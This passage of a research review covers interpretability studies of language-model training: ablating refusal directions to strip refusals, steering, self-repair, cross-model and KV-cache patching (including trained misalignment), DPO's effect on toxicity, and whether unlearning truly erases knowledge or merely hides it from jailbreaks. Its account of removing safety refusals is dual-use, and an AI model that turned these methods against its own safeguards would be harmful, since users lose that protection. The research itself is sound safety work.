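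In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a single direction also affects refusal in models that do not use attention. One of these, Falcon-Mamba, carries information from token to token in a running state. Removing its refusal direction raised its rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 41.5%, while removing a random direction resulted in a rate of about 9%.

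In RWKV-6, another model without attention, the researchers removed a refusal direction that they had translated from Llama, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 3.0% to 54.7%. But removing a random direction instead raised it to 32.3%, so more than half of the increase may not be specific to refusal.

The single-direction result is weakest in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reblitz-Richardson tried removing directions taken from three places in the text of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals on new requests into coherent answers, and removing one from the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing a direction averaged over all of the reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent.

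Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, report a milder failure in four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. Ablation did raise compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered the models' performance on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, which may explain why their results for GPT-OSS-20B differ.

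Yamaguchi and colleagues' other experiments suggest why reasoning models differ. They started one small model's reasoning with one of two sentences that meant nearly the same thing. Over 15 attempts each, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 with one sentence and 0.00 with the other. A decision the model has written out can affect the answer through those words, so removing one direction from the activations may not block that effect.

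### Different kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested only refusals of harmful requests. Models also decline requests that are ambiguous, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026). In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, though some pairs were nearly at right angles.

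Steering with any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unedited models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of each group, whichever direction the researchers added. The refusals differed mainly in wording. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma stress that it is not human.

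Part of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since a dose that makes a model refuse nearly everything leaves little room for differences. But the researchers found much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals at weaker doses. The one clear exception was in Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at about 50%.

Removing the directions produced much larger differences. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared on a common set of harmful prompts. The last column uses a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

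| Model | Weakest of the 11 | Median | Strongest of the 11 | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Geometry explains much of the contrast between adding and removing. Suppose directions A and B have a cosine of 0.5. Adding 10 units of A also adds 5 units of B, so adding enough of either raises both. But if an activation consists of 10 units of B, removing A only lowers B's value to 7.5. Similar effects under steering are therefore weak evidence that the 11 directions share a mechanism.

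Removing the mixed direction, which is still a single direction, stopped 70% to 87% of refusals. Averaging over many kinds of refusal keeps what they have in common and tends to cancel the rest. This fits the researchers' view that refusals share a core but also have parts specific to each kind.

The figures for individual directions deserve less weight because they are hard to reconcile with the pooled test. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that are ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. In the pooled test, however, removing the main safety direction in Gemma stopped only 1.8% of refusals.

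Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, separated two kinds of refusal in the same Gemma model. In one run they ablated the 250 SAE latents most associated with harmful requests, and in another the 250 most associated with questions about the model's own instructions.

| Latents removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
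| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request latents | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference latents | 95% | 35% |

Removing random latents changed neither rate. General damage can't easily explain this pattern, because each edit mainly affected its own kind of refusal. However, the evidence is thin, with only about 20 prompts of each kind, and a second measure weakens the result for the self-reference latents. After those latents were removed, a grader model judged that 90% of the replies to questions about the model were still refusals or deflections, so the edit had mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers.

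Refusal of harmful requests in several ordinary chat models can fairly be described as "mediated by a single direction", in the sense that one edit removes most of those refusals. This description does not apply to refusal in general, nor does it mean that the direction is unique. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares two methods of selecting the 1% of neurons that matter most for refusal. In four models, the two sets overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet the researchers could install refusal with either set.

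### Broken text counted as compliance

Ablation can also stop refusals by making the model's text incoherent, and common measures of refusal do not detect this. Bosco and Srinivasan translated a refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral 7B and removed it there. The measured rate of harmful compliance was 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the answers passed a coherence check, so almost none of the apparent compliance was real. The researchers rightly excluded the result from their evidence.

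Broken text can be mis-scored in either direction, depending on the measure. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish would count as a non-refusal. They partly guarded against this with the classifier for harmful content, because broken text is unlikely to both lower refusals and raise harmful content. However, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that the same classifier marked some broken answers as safe, which could make a broken model look safe. Bosco and Srinivasan's main judge was a later version of that classifier, and it scored broken text as compliance.

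A more reliable measure counts an answer as compliance only if it is coherent. Removing one direction from GPT-OSS-20B stopped 88% of refusals, but by this measure the result is not evidence that refusal depends on that direction.

### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a feature that has a backup, and some attention heads in GPT-2 small appear to have backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this *self-repair* for individual attention heads. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied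 widely from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model made up more than the head had contributed, so the model did better without the head.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing one part usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

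Prakash and colleagues found signs of self-repair in refusal. They searched Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B for sets of SAE latents whose joint removal stopped refusals. In these sets, 77 of 110 latents in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter.

Leaving the inactive latents out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which the model complied from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Ablating a latent that stays inactive changes nothing, so the most plausible explanation is that removing the active latents switched on the inactive ones, which then helped produce the refusal.

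If refusals continue after an ablation, a substitute may be responsible. Ablating a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, blocks any substitute that writes along the same direction, but the model can still refuse through a different direction. This could also explain the 4% result on GPT-OSS-20B.

### Doses outside the normal range

An edit can also give a feature a value it never has on real prompts. Ablation sets the value to zero, which may be far from normal. If a feature averages 60 on harmful requests and 40 on harmless ones, zero is 40 below the harmless average, which is twice the gap between the two averages. The model's response to such a value may reveal little about how it distinguishes the two kinds of request.

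How researchers remove a direction can matter as much as which direction they remove. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo 3 by two methods. Changing the model's weights ended refusals, as in the table above. Projecting the direction out of the activations at a single layer changed the decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but 33 went from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance. Removing random directions in the same way changed no decisions. The direction clearly affects whether OLMo refuses, but removing it ended refusals only when the weights were changed.

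When researchers add a feature, they can choose any dose. Khindkar and Povarova measured doses as multiples of the natural gap, which is the difference between the feature's average on one kind of prompt and its average on ordinary questions. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the text stayed coherent at up to twice the natural gap. In a late layer, 1.5 times the gap made every answer incoherent. Smaller models became incoherent at lower doses. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a dose equal to the natural gap made at least 40% of the answers incoherent.

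The amount Arditi and colleagues added also matched the natural gap, which is a point in favour of their result. But they added it at every token, although they had measured the gap at only one.

Setting features to their normal levels causes refusal much less often than strong steering does. Khindkar and Povarova set the 250 harmful-request latents to their average level on harmful requests, then gave Gemma 50 harmless questions. It refused 8 of them (16%), compared with none in 150 trials with random latents. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports a similar figure for Gemma 2 2B. Silencing a single feature could end refusal, but returning one feature to its level on the original, refused prompt restored refusal on only 27 of 182 altered prompts (14.8%). Near-total refusal under strong steering therefore shows that a feature can force refusal at a high enough level,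 but at its normal level the same feature may not be sufficient without others.

### What these tests leave open about training

These experiments all test expression, so they can show that the finished model relies on a direction to refuse. The results could be the same whether safety training created the direction, strengthened an existing one, or connected an existing one to refusals. The experiments also don't measure the removed share, because ablation sets the feature to zero, which was probably not its value before training.

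Researchers have to look at earlier versions of the model to find out where the direction came from, and the evidence so far is mixed. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that models already refuse many harmful requests before any chat training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in these base models. This suggests that safety training amplifies something already present.

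Reblitz-Richardson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. The study compared the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model with the finished model's refusal direction. The cosine was 0.155, which is far below 1 but about twice 0.07, a value rarely exceeded by matched random directions. It barely changed over 13 late pretraining checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson infers that training after pretraining built most of the refusal direction. That is plausible, but the cosine measures only how closely the two directions align. The base model might refuse through a different direction, and safety training might have moved that mechanism to a new one.

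The same problem arises when fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests and its refusal direction is less active afterwards. The fine-tuning may have damaged the components that write the direction, but the drop in activity alone does not show this.

Arditi and colleagues reduced the direction's activity in a small Qwen model without changing the weights. They added an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to make a model comply, to harmful requests. The direction's activity dropped to about its level on harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Fine-tuning could cause a similar drop by changing what reaches those heads, and ablating the direction in the original model would not show whether this had happened.

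## Moving activations from one model into the other

*Cross-model patching* comes closer than ablation or steering to measuring the effect of the training change itself, because it uses values that training produced rather than values the experimenter chose. The experimenter runs both models on the same prompt and copies one component's activation, such as the output of an attention head, from the trained model into the original. The reproduced share is the part of the gain that this recovers, and copying in the opposite direction gives the removed share. Researchers first used the method to study an ordinary gain in skill, and they now also use it to measure what a model has forgotten and to transplant a persona.

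### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching to explain why training Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at tracking which object is in which box. Each model was given a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B with full fine-tuning, were right 82% of the time.

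Much of the mechanism was already present in Llama-7B. The team found 72 attention heads that kept the accuracy at 66% when every other head's output was fixed at its average. "Position detector" heads detect the right object's position in the list, "position transmitter" heads carry that position to the last token, and "value fetcher" heads use it to retrieve the object and copy it to the output. The same 72 heads on their own gave 73% accuracy in Goat and 72% in FLoat.

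To find what had improved, the team copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to the full 82%, and copying only the position transmitters' outputs also produced a substantial gain. The two gains add up to more than the total improvement because the heads work in series. A better position signal makes Llama's own value fetchers more accurate, and the copied value fetcher outputs already include that benefit.

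The value fetchers' perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because their output contains the answer. In the same study, when value fetcher outputs are patched in from a different prompt whose answer is "cup", the model tends to answer "cup" even if its own prompt mentions no cup. Copying these outputs from Goat therefore gives Llama the right object whenever Goat has found it, regardless of what training changed to help Goat find it. Copying the position transmitters' outputs is more informative, because Llama still has to look up the object itself.

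Part of the gain may instead have come from reducing interference between heads. Goat uses a larger set of 175 heads for the task. When the team kept only those heads active in the original Llama, without changing its weights, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, a gain of 11 points compared with 16 from training. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the silenced heads work against the right answer. The corresponding set of heads from FLoat raised Llama only to 69%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

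A patch can also fail even when it copies the right features, because two models can encode the same information along different directions or at different scales. These patches worked, so the two models were compatible enough. A failed patch is harder to interpret, so researchers should first check that copying the complete activation works.

### A plausible feature that carries little of the gain

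Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, report a failed patch that incompatibility is unlikely to explain. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" June is month 6, so the sum is 6 + 4 = 10 and the answer is October. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it answered only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions correctly, with sums going up to 96. Training a LoRA on the correct answers for sums up to 24 raised overall accuracy to 71.9%.

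Earlier research had found that Llama represents the numbers in these questions as points on circles, known as *Fourier features*. On a circle with period T, the number v is at

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On a circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at the same point, so the circle encodes the last digit. Fine-tuning made the circles for the sum fit an ideal circle more closely, raising R² by 0.23 on average for periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and by about 0.04 for other periods.

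The team then trained a second LoRA without using any answers, only to move the layer 18 activations for the starting month and the offset (the number of months to add) towards ideal circles. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. The same training in random planes gave 28.4%, which is worse than no training, and assigning the numbers to the wrong points on the circles gave 10.2%. These controls show that the gain depended on training the right planes towards the right targets. A natural explanation is that the model answers better because its circles are sharper.

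Patching did not support that conclusion. Todd and colleagues copied the trained model's position on each of these circles, 14 dimensions in all, into the original model at layer 18. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, less than 3% of the gain, and copying a random subspace of the same size did about as well. The result was the same for both LoRAs. Each LoRA had changed the weights of only one early layer, so the layers after 18 were identical in the two models and should have been able to use the copied values.

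The researchers next looked for directions that did account for the gain. For each question, they subtracted the original model's activation at layer 18 from the trained model's. They then calculated the directions along which these differences were largest and copied activations only along those directions.

| Directions copied | From the model trained on answers | From the model trained on circles |
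|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Trained model, no patch | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Copying 64 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered about 99% of the gain from training on circles. Todd and colleagues report that 16 directions recovered 91% to 94% of the trained models' performance, but that figure includes the accuracy the original model already had. A random patch would score about 50% by the same measure. The 16 directions recovered 82% of the gain for one model and 88% for the other.

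### Recovering a gain without explaining it

The difference directions recover the gain because the team chose the directions in which the two models differ most, whatever the difference represents. With enough of these directions, patching them amounts to patching the whole vector, so high recovery is unsurprising. The result does show that the useful change fits into a small subspace.

To find out what the subspace represents, the researchers replaced its contents with averages. Copying the 16 strongest directions unchanged from the model trained on circles gave 68.9%. Replacing each question's values in those directions with the average over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%, but averaging over questions with the same offset gave 22.2%, well below the original model. The sum therefore made the differences useful, even though the offset accounted for more of their variation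 (64% against 44%).

The directions seem to carry mainly a better representation of the sum. This is a partial explanation, but it has the same problem as the value fetchers. The sum determines the month, so the patch gives the original model something close to the answer.

The failed patch shows that the circles for the starting month and the offset at layer 18 don't carry the gain in the finished model, but Fourier features elsewhere in the model might. Earlier research had located the addition at layer 18, but the sharper values may have arrived too late to affect it. In the trained model, they could have improved the sum in earlier layers, whereas copying them in at layer 18 leaves the original model with its old sum. Patching the same circles at earlier layers would test this, as would patching the circles for the sum.

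Training on the circles was enough to produce the improvement, but most of the improvement came through activations outside those circles. Accuracy still reached 61.9% when the targets were the model's own imperfect positions, spread further apart, instead of perfect circles. The 73.3% accuracy came from the best of many configurations. When the researchers selected configurations by their accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both kinds of training averaged 62.8%.

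A second task gave a similar result. Llama had to continue text wrapped to a fixed line width, and its line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. Training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6 characters. Training only the shape of a three-dimensional helix that represents the character count reduced it to 7.3. Copying the helix values from either trained model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9, reproducing 7% to 10% of the improvement from training.

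Copying 64 of the difference directions at the helix's layer had no benefit, and 1,024 were needed to recover 68% of the gain from helix training. Removing the helix from the original model also had little effect at the line widths used in training, while removing three other directions that track the character count did serious damage. Later layers may therefore make little use of the helix, even though researchers can read the count from it.

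### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Cross-model patches can also show when a trained behaviour arises. As a model processes a text, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this *KV cache*. If the original model shows the trained behaviour when it generates an answer from the trained model's cache, training must have changed how the model processes the prompt.

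In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran this test in both directions on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They used LoRA to train 12 behaviours into each model, including always answering in German, giving harmful advice and extracting data into a fixed format. The table summarises the main patterns.

| | Trained model loses the behaviour with the old cache | Trained model keeps the behaviour with the old cache |
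|---|---|---|
| **Original model shows the behaviour with the new cache** | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, broad misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Original model does not show it with the new cache** | Broad misalignment in Qwen, if the patch omits the last prompt token | Data extraction, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

In the top right and bottom left cells, the cache and the weights interact. For step-by-step reasoning in Llama, either the new cache or the new weights is enough alone. For misalignment in Qwen, neither is enough alone unless the patch includes the last prompt token.

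That single token matters a great deal for misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen 2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none with its own cache and 4.8% when it used the trained model's cache for both the prompt and the answer, so the patch reproduced two thirds of the effect. Patching token by token produced the largest shifts at the system prompt, the formatting tokens and the last prompt token. Most of these tokens are identical in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that training writes the behaviour into them for that reason.

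Where the behaviour arises also depends on the training settings. With the standard LoRA learning rate, Qwen stopped answering in German when it had the old cache. At 20 times that rate, it still answered in German 86% of the time. After full fine-tuning at a high learning rate, the trained model answered in German 97% of the time with the old cache, while the original model did so only 21% of the time with the new cache. So a finding about where a behaviour arises in one fine-tuned model may not apply to another trained on the same data.

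Loos and Eberle copied everything the model had stored about the prompt, so their patches show when a behaviour arises but do not identify a feature responsible for it. Their misalignment results are equally compatible with a persona direction that switches on at the end of the prompt and with many other changes at the same tokens.

### Where signals gather and where weights changed

An activation can change even if the component that produces it has not. In the months experiment, training changed the weights only at layer 3 or 4, but copying activations at layer 18 recovered nearly all of the gain. A researcher who didn't know where the LoRA was might have concluded that training had modified layer 18.

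*Weight Patching* tries to find the modified components directly by copying one component's weights, instead of its activation, from the trained model into the original. Everything upstream keeps its original weights, so any effect must come from the copied ones. The paper compares weight and activation patches between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on instructions such as writing in capital letters. It scores both kinds of patch by how far they move the base model's activations towards a difference-in-means direction for the instruction.

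In Llama 3.2 3B, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. (A *neuron* here is a unit in the layers between attention layers. It adds its own fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active it is.) Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that ability. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The proposed explanation is that training changed the early neurons, which produce a signal that the heads gather and pass on.

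As a check, the study traced which earlier neurons supply the 20 most important heads. On average, weight patching had also selected 35% of the neurons found for each head. Some of this agreement is expected, because both methods tend to select neurons whose weights changed a lot. Testing every neuron exactly would have taken about 25 hours per model even at this size, so the study screened neurons with an approximation. The approximation's top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact method's by 80% in the 3B model but only 49% in a 13B model.

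The contrast between heads and neurons may also be exaggerated. The method copies all of a neuron's weights but leaves out a head's key and value weights, which several heads can share. If training changed a head mainly through those weights, the head's score would be too low. Copying one component at a time also misses changes that work only in combination, because the rest of the model still has its old weights.

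### How preference training lowers toxicity

The difference between a component that matters and one that carries the training effect is central to a dispute about *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. It can make a model's output less toxic. Lee and colleagues (2024) attributed this to reduced activity in a few "toxic neurons", whose vectors push the output towards swearing and insults.

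Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this claim in four models. They trained a linear classifier to find a toxicity direction in each model and selected the 256 neurons whose vectors were most aligned with it. They then set these neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and measured the toxicity of its output on 1,199 provocative prompts. A classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1.

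| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

By this measure, the toxic neurons therefore explain at most a quarter of the drop, and almost none of it in two of the models. Patching a wider set, every neuron that pushed towards toxicity before DPO and did so less afterwards, still reproduced only 41% of the drop in GPT-2 Medium and 3% in Llama.

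Yang and colleagues propose instead that DPO makes small changes to nearly all neurons. They divide the neurons that moved the output away from toxicity into four groups, by whether the neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activity was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% of the drop in toxicity in Llama, 94% in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2 Medium.

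Shares above 100% are possible here because the patch leaves out the neurons that worked in the opposite direction, so it can reduce toxicity more than DPO did. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the output away from toxicity after DPO, and the rest moved it towards toxicity. The high totals are weak evidence that the four groups are a real mechanism, because the researchers selected these neurons for having moved the output away from toxicity, and they make up more than half of the network. The patch also lowered a measure of general language quality in GPT-2 Medium from 0.193 to 0.170, while DPO left it at 0.195.

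The evidence against the toxic neurons is stronger than the evidence for the four groups, but it comes only from measuring how much of the drop patching reproduced. The patch also gave each neuron one average value for all prompts and tokens, which could understate the effect of neurons that matter only just before an insult. Restoring the toxic neurons' old activity in the DPO-trained models, prompt by prompt, would show how much of the drop disappears without their change. That share could be well above 24% if their effect depends on the other changes DPO made.

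## Whether unlearning removed knowledge or hid it

*Unlearning* is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as a person's private details or information useful for building weapons, without harming its other abilities. Developers supply a *forget set* of material the model should forget and usually a *retain set* of material it should keep. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training on the forget set to make the model less likely to produce that material. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or push its activations on the topic towards a random direction.

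Suppose a model used to answer that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and after unlearning it no longer does. At least three mechanisms would produce the same silence:

- **The knowledge is gone.** Nothing in the weights connects the organisation to 1948 any more.
- **The retrieval route is cut.** Some components would still produce "1948" if earlier layers activated them, but the earlier layers no longer do.
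- **The output is suppressed.** The middle layers still arrive at 1948, and later layers keep it out of the answer.

Anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the last two. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Unlearning has removed the founding year only if the final weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949 and the model learned that instead. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so researchers use tests that should give different results for the three mechanisms.

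| Test | Knowledge gone | Retrieval cut | Output suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the model's activations still carry the answer? | No | No | Yes |
| Do the old components produce it when given the right input? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does training on other forgotten facts bring it back? | No | Possibly | Probably |

A single method can also do some of each, for example by weakening a stored fact and suppressing what remains of it.

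### Putting the old pieces back

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to each forget ten well-known concepts, then restored the models' original parts piece by piece. For the unlearning, they used DPO and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

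Their experiment relies on a common view of how models store facts. A layer of neurons outputs the sum of its neurons' fixed vectors, each scaled by that neuron's activity:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

On this view the *value vectors* v hold the facts, and the *coefficients* m determine which facts the model retrieves. Attention heads then carry the retrieved information to where the model needs it. Hong and colleagues restored the coefficients, the value vectors or the attention outputs, in five consecutive layers at a time. They measured the effect with a *Knowledge Recovery Score*:

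1 − (distance from the original model after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

The distance is the mean squared difference between two models' scores for the possible next tokens, averaged over 30 tokens of each answer. For instance, if restoring a part cuts the distance from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75.

| Part restored | Knowledge Recovery Score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 |
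| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors and changed how the model retrieves it. The score for restoring the value vectors is weak evidence on its own, because a value vector contributes nothing while its neuron is inactive. Restoring it would have little effect even if unlearning had damaged it. The score for restoring the coefficients is better evidence, because that experiment kept the unlearned value vectors, and they produced nearly the original output once the right neurons were active.

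However, the restored coefficients came from the original model, whose earlier layers had already retrieved the fact. Copying these coefficients into the unlearned model gives it something close to the answer, as with the value fetcher heads in the box-tracking study. The experiment therefore shows that the last layers can still produce the answer when given those coefficients, but not whether the unlearned model's own earlier layers still contain the fact. All three mechanisms remain possible for those earlier layers.

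### A model that never learned the facts

In unlearning research, unlike most other studies of training, researchers can build an example of complete success. This is a *retrained reference model*, which goes through the same training without the forget set. Training one takes little compute when the facts are invented. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on all the pairs (the *full model*) and another on all but the forget set (the reference model). They then apply an unlearning method to the full model.

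A model that never learned a fact can still confidently answer a question about it. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked the reference model, which had never seen the forget set, for the name of a geology author born in Karachi in 1975. The right answer was Hina Ameen, but the model confidently answered "Anaya Jehangir". It also correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget set's answers, since much of any answer is predictable phrasing. A model that replies "I don't know" or gets every token wrong is therefore behaving differently from one that never saw the data.

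In May 2026, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used the reference model to calibrate a cross-model patch. For each question, their *unlearning depth score* takes five steps:

1. Give the full model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token in the key part of the answer, such as a name or a title.
2. At one layer, replace the full model's activations at the positions that predict those tokens with the reference model's activations. Call the average drop in log-probability D_ref.
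3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations, and call the drop D_unl.
4. Divide D_unl by D_ref. Count anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.
5. Repeat for every layer, skip those where D_ref is 0.05 or less, and average the rest, with each layer weighted by its D_ref.

Suppose that at one layer the reference model's activations lower the answer's log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5. The layer scores 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.25. An answer token that started at 90% probability would fall to about 12% with the reference model's activations but only to about 55% with the unlearned model's, so the unlearned model's activations must still carry much of what distinguishes a model that knows the fact from one that does not. If a second layer has drops of 1.0 and 0.8, it scores 0.8. The score for the question is the average of the layer scores, weighted by the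 reference model's drops, which is (2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.8) / 3.0 = 0.43.

Lee and colleagues tested the measure on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model of each kind, the measure ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, did so 65% of the time. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) used CKA and similar measures to study whether unlearning is reversible, and this result suggests that such measures are weak evidence of what a model knows. However, none of the 60 models had learned the facts and then had them hidden by unlearning, which is the case the measure is meant to detect.

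The researchers then scored eight unlearning methods on a model with 1 billion weights. The table shows each method's result at its best settings, which they chose without considering depth.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate its own old outputs with the correct token's score lowered | 0.87 |
| AltPO | Prefer a plausible alternative to the original answer | 0.82 |
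| SimNPO | Make the original answer less likely, adjusting for its length | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the original answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Move activations on the forget set towards a random direction | 0.67 |
| NPO | Make the original answer less likely than it was before unlearning | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.52 |
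| IdkNLL | Reply "I don't know" | 0.25 |

A score of 0.77 best separated the models that had seen the forget set from those that had not, and only UNDIAL and AltPO scored above it. The ranking depends heavily on the settings. When the researchers considered depth in choosing them, NPO's score rose by 0.20, which would put it level with AltPO.

The low scores are the most informative. IdkNLL's result is good evidence of suppression, because the answer was still in the model's activations when it replied "I don't know". In one IdkNLL model, questions about names, titles and biographical details all scored below 0.05. Yes/no questions scored 0.62, perhaps because "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes", but there were only 21 of them.

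High scores are harder to interpret, partly because damage can look like erasure. Patching meaningless activations into the full model would also lower the answer's log-probability, and any drop larger than the reference model's counts as perfect unlearning. UNDIAL, for example, had the best depth score but resembled the reference model very poorly on *membership inference* tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. A control with random noise of the same size as the change unlearning made would show how much of a high score reflects damage.

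The other reason is that the score measures activations, and knowledge can remain in the weights without reaching them. If unlearning only stopped the model from retrieving the knowledge, the activations would no longer contain the answer and the score would be high. This may happen with RMU, which is designed to scramble activations on the forget set. Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers trained on the activations of RMU models fail to find the forgotten knowledge, yet people have extracted it from those models with jailbreaks. A high depth score is therefore evidence against output suppression, but it can't establish that the knowledge is gone.

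### Which model reads the activations

A different problem could make the depth score too low. The full model, which receives the patch, already contains the fact, so its later layers may produce the answer themselves. A correct output therefore doesn't prove that the patched activation contained the answer. Kim and colleagues raised this objection to earlier patching methods in September 2026. They do not mention the depth score, but the objection applies to it.

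The comparison with the reference model answers part of the objection. When the full model receives the reference model's activations, its later layers can also fill in the answer, and the score excludes any layer at which they fully succeed. But an unlearned model's activations may contain fragments of the fact that the reference model's do not. Because the full model stores the fact, it might rebuild the whole answer from fragments that would be useless to a model that doesn't.

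One of Lee and colleagues' examples has two possible explanations. They tested an IdkDPO model on a question whose answer was "historical fiction", using their own measure and the *logit lens*, which applies a model's output step to its middle layers to show which words are most likely at that point. The logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, while their measure gave a depth score of 0.21. They explain that unlearning had distorted the activations so that the output step could no longer decode them, but the full model's remaining layers could correct the distortion. It is also possible that the activations held only part of a familiar fact and those layers supplied the rest.

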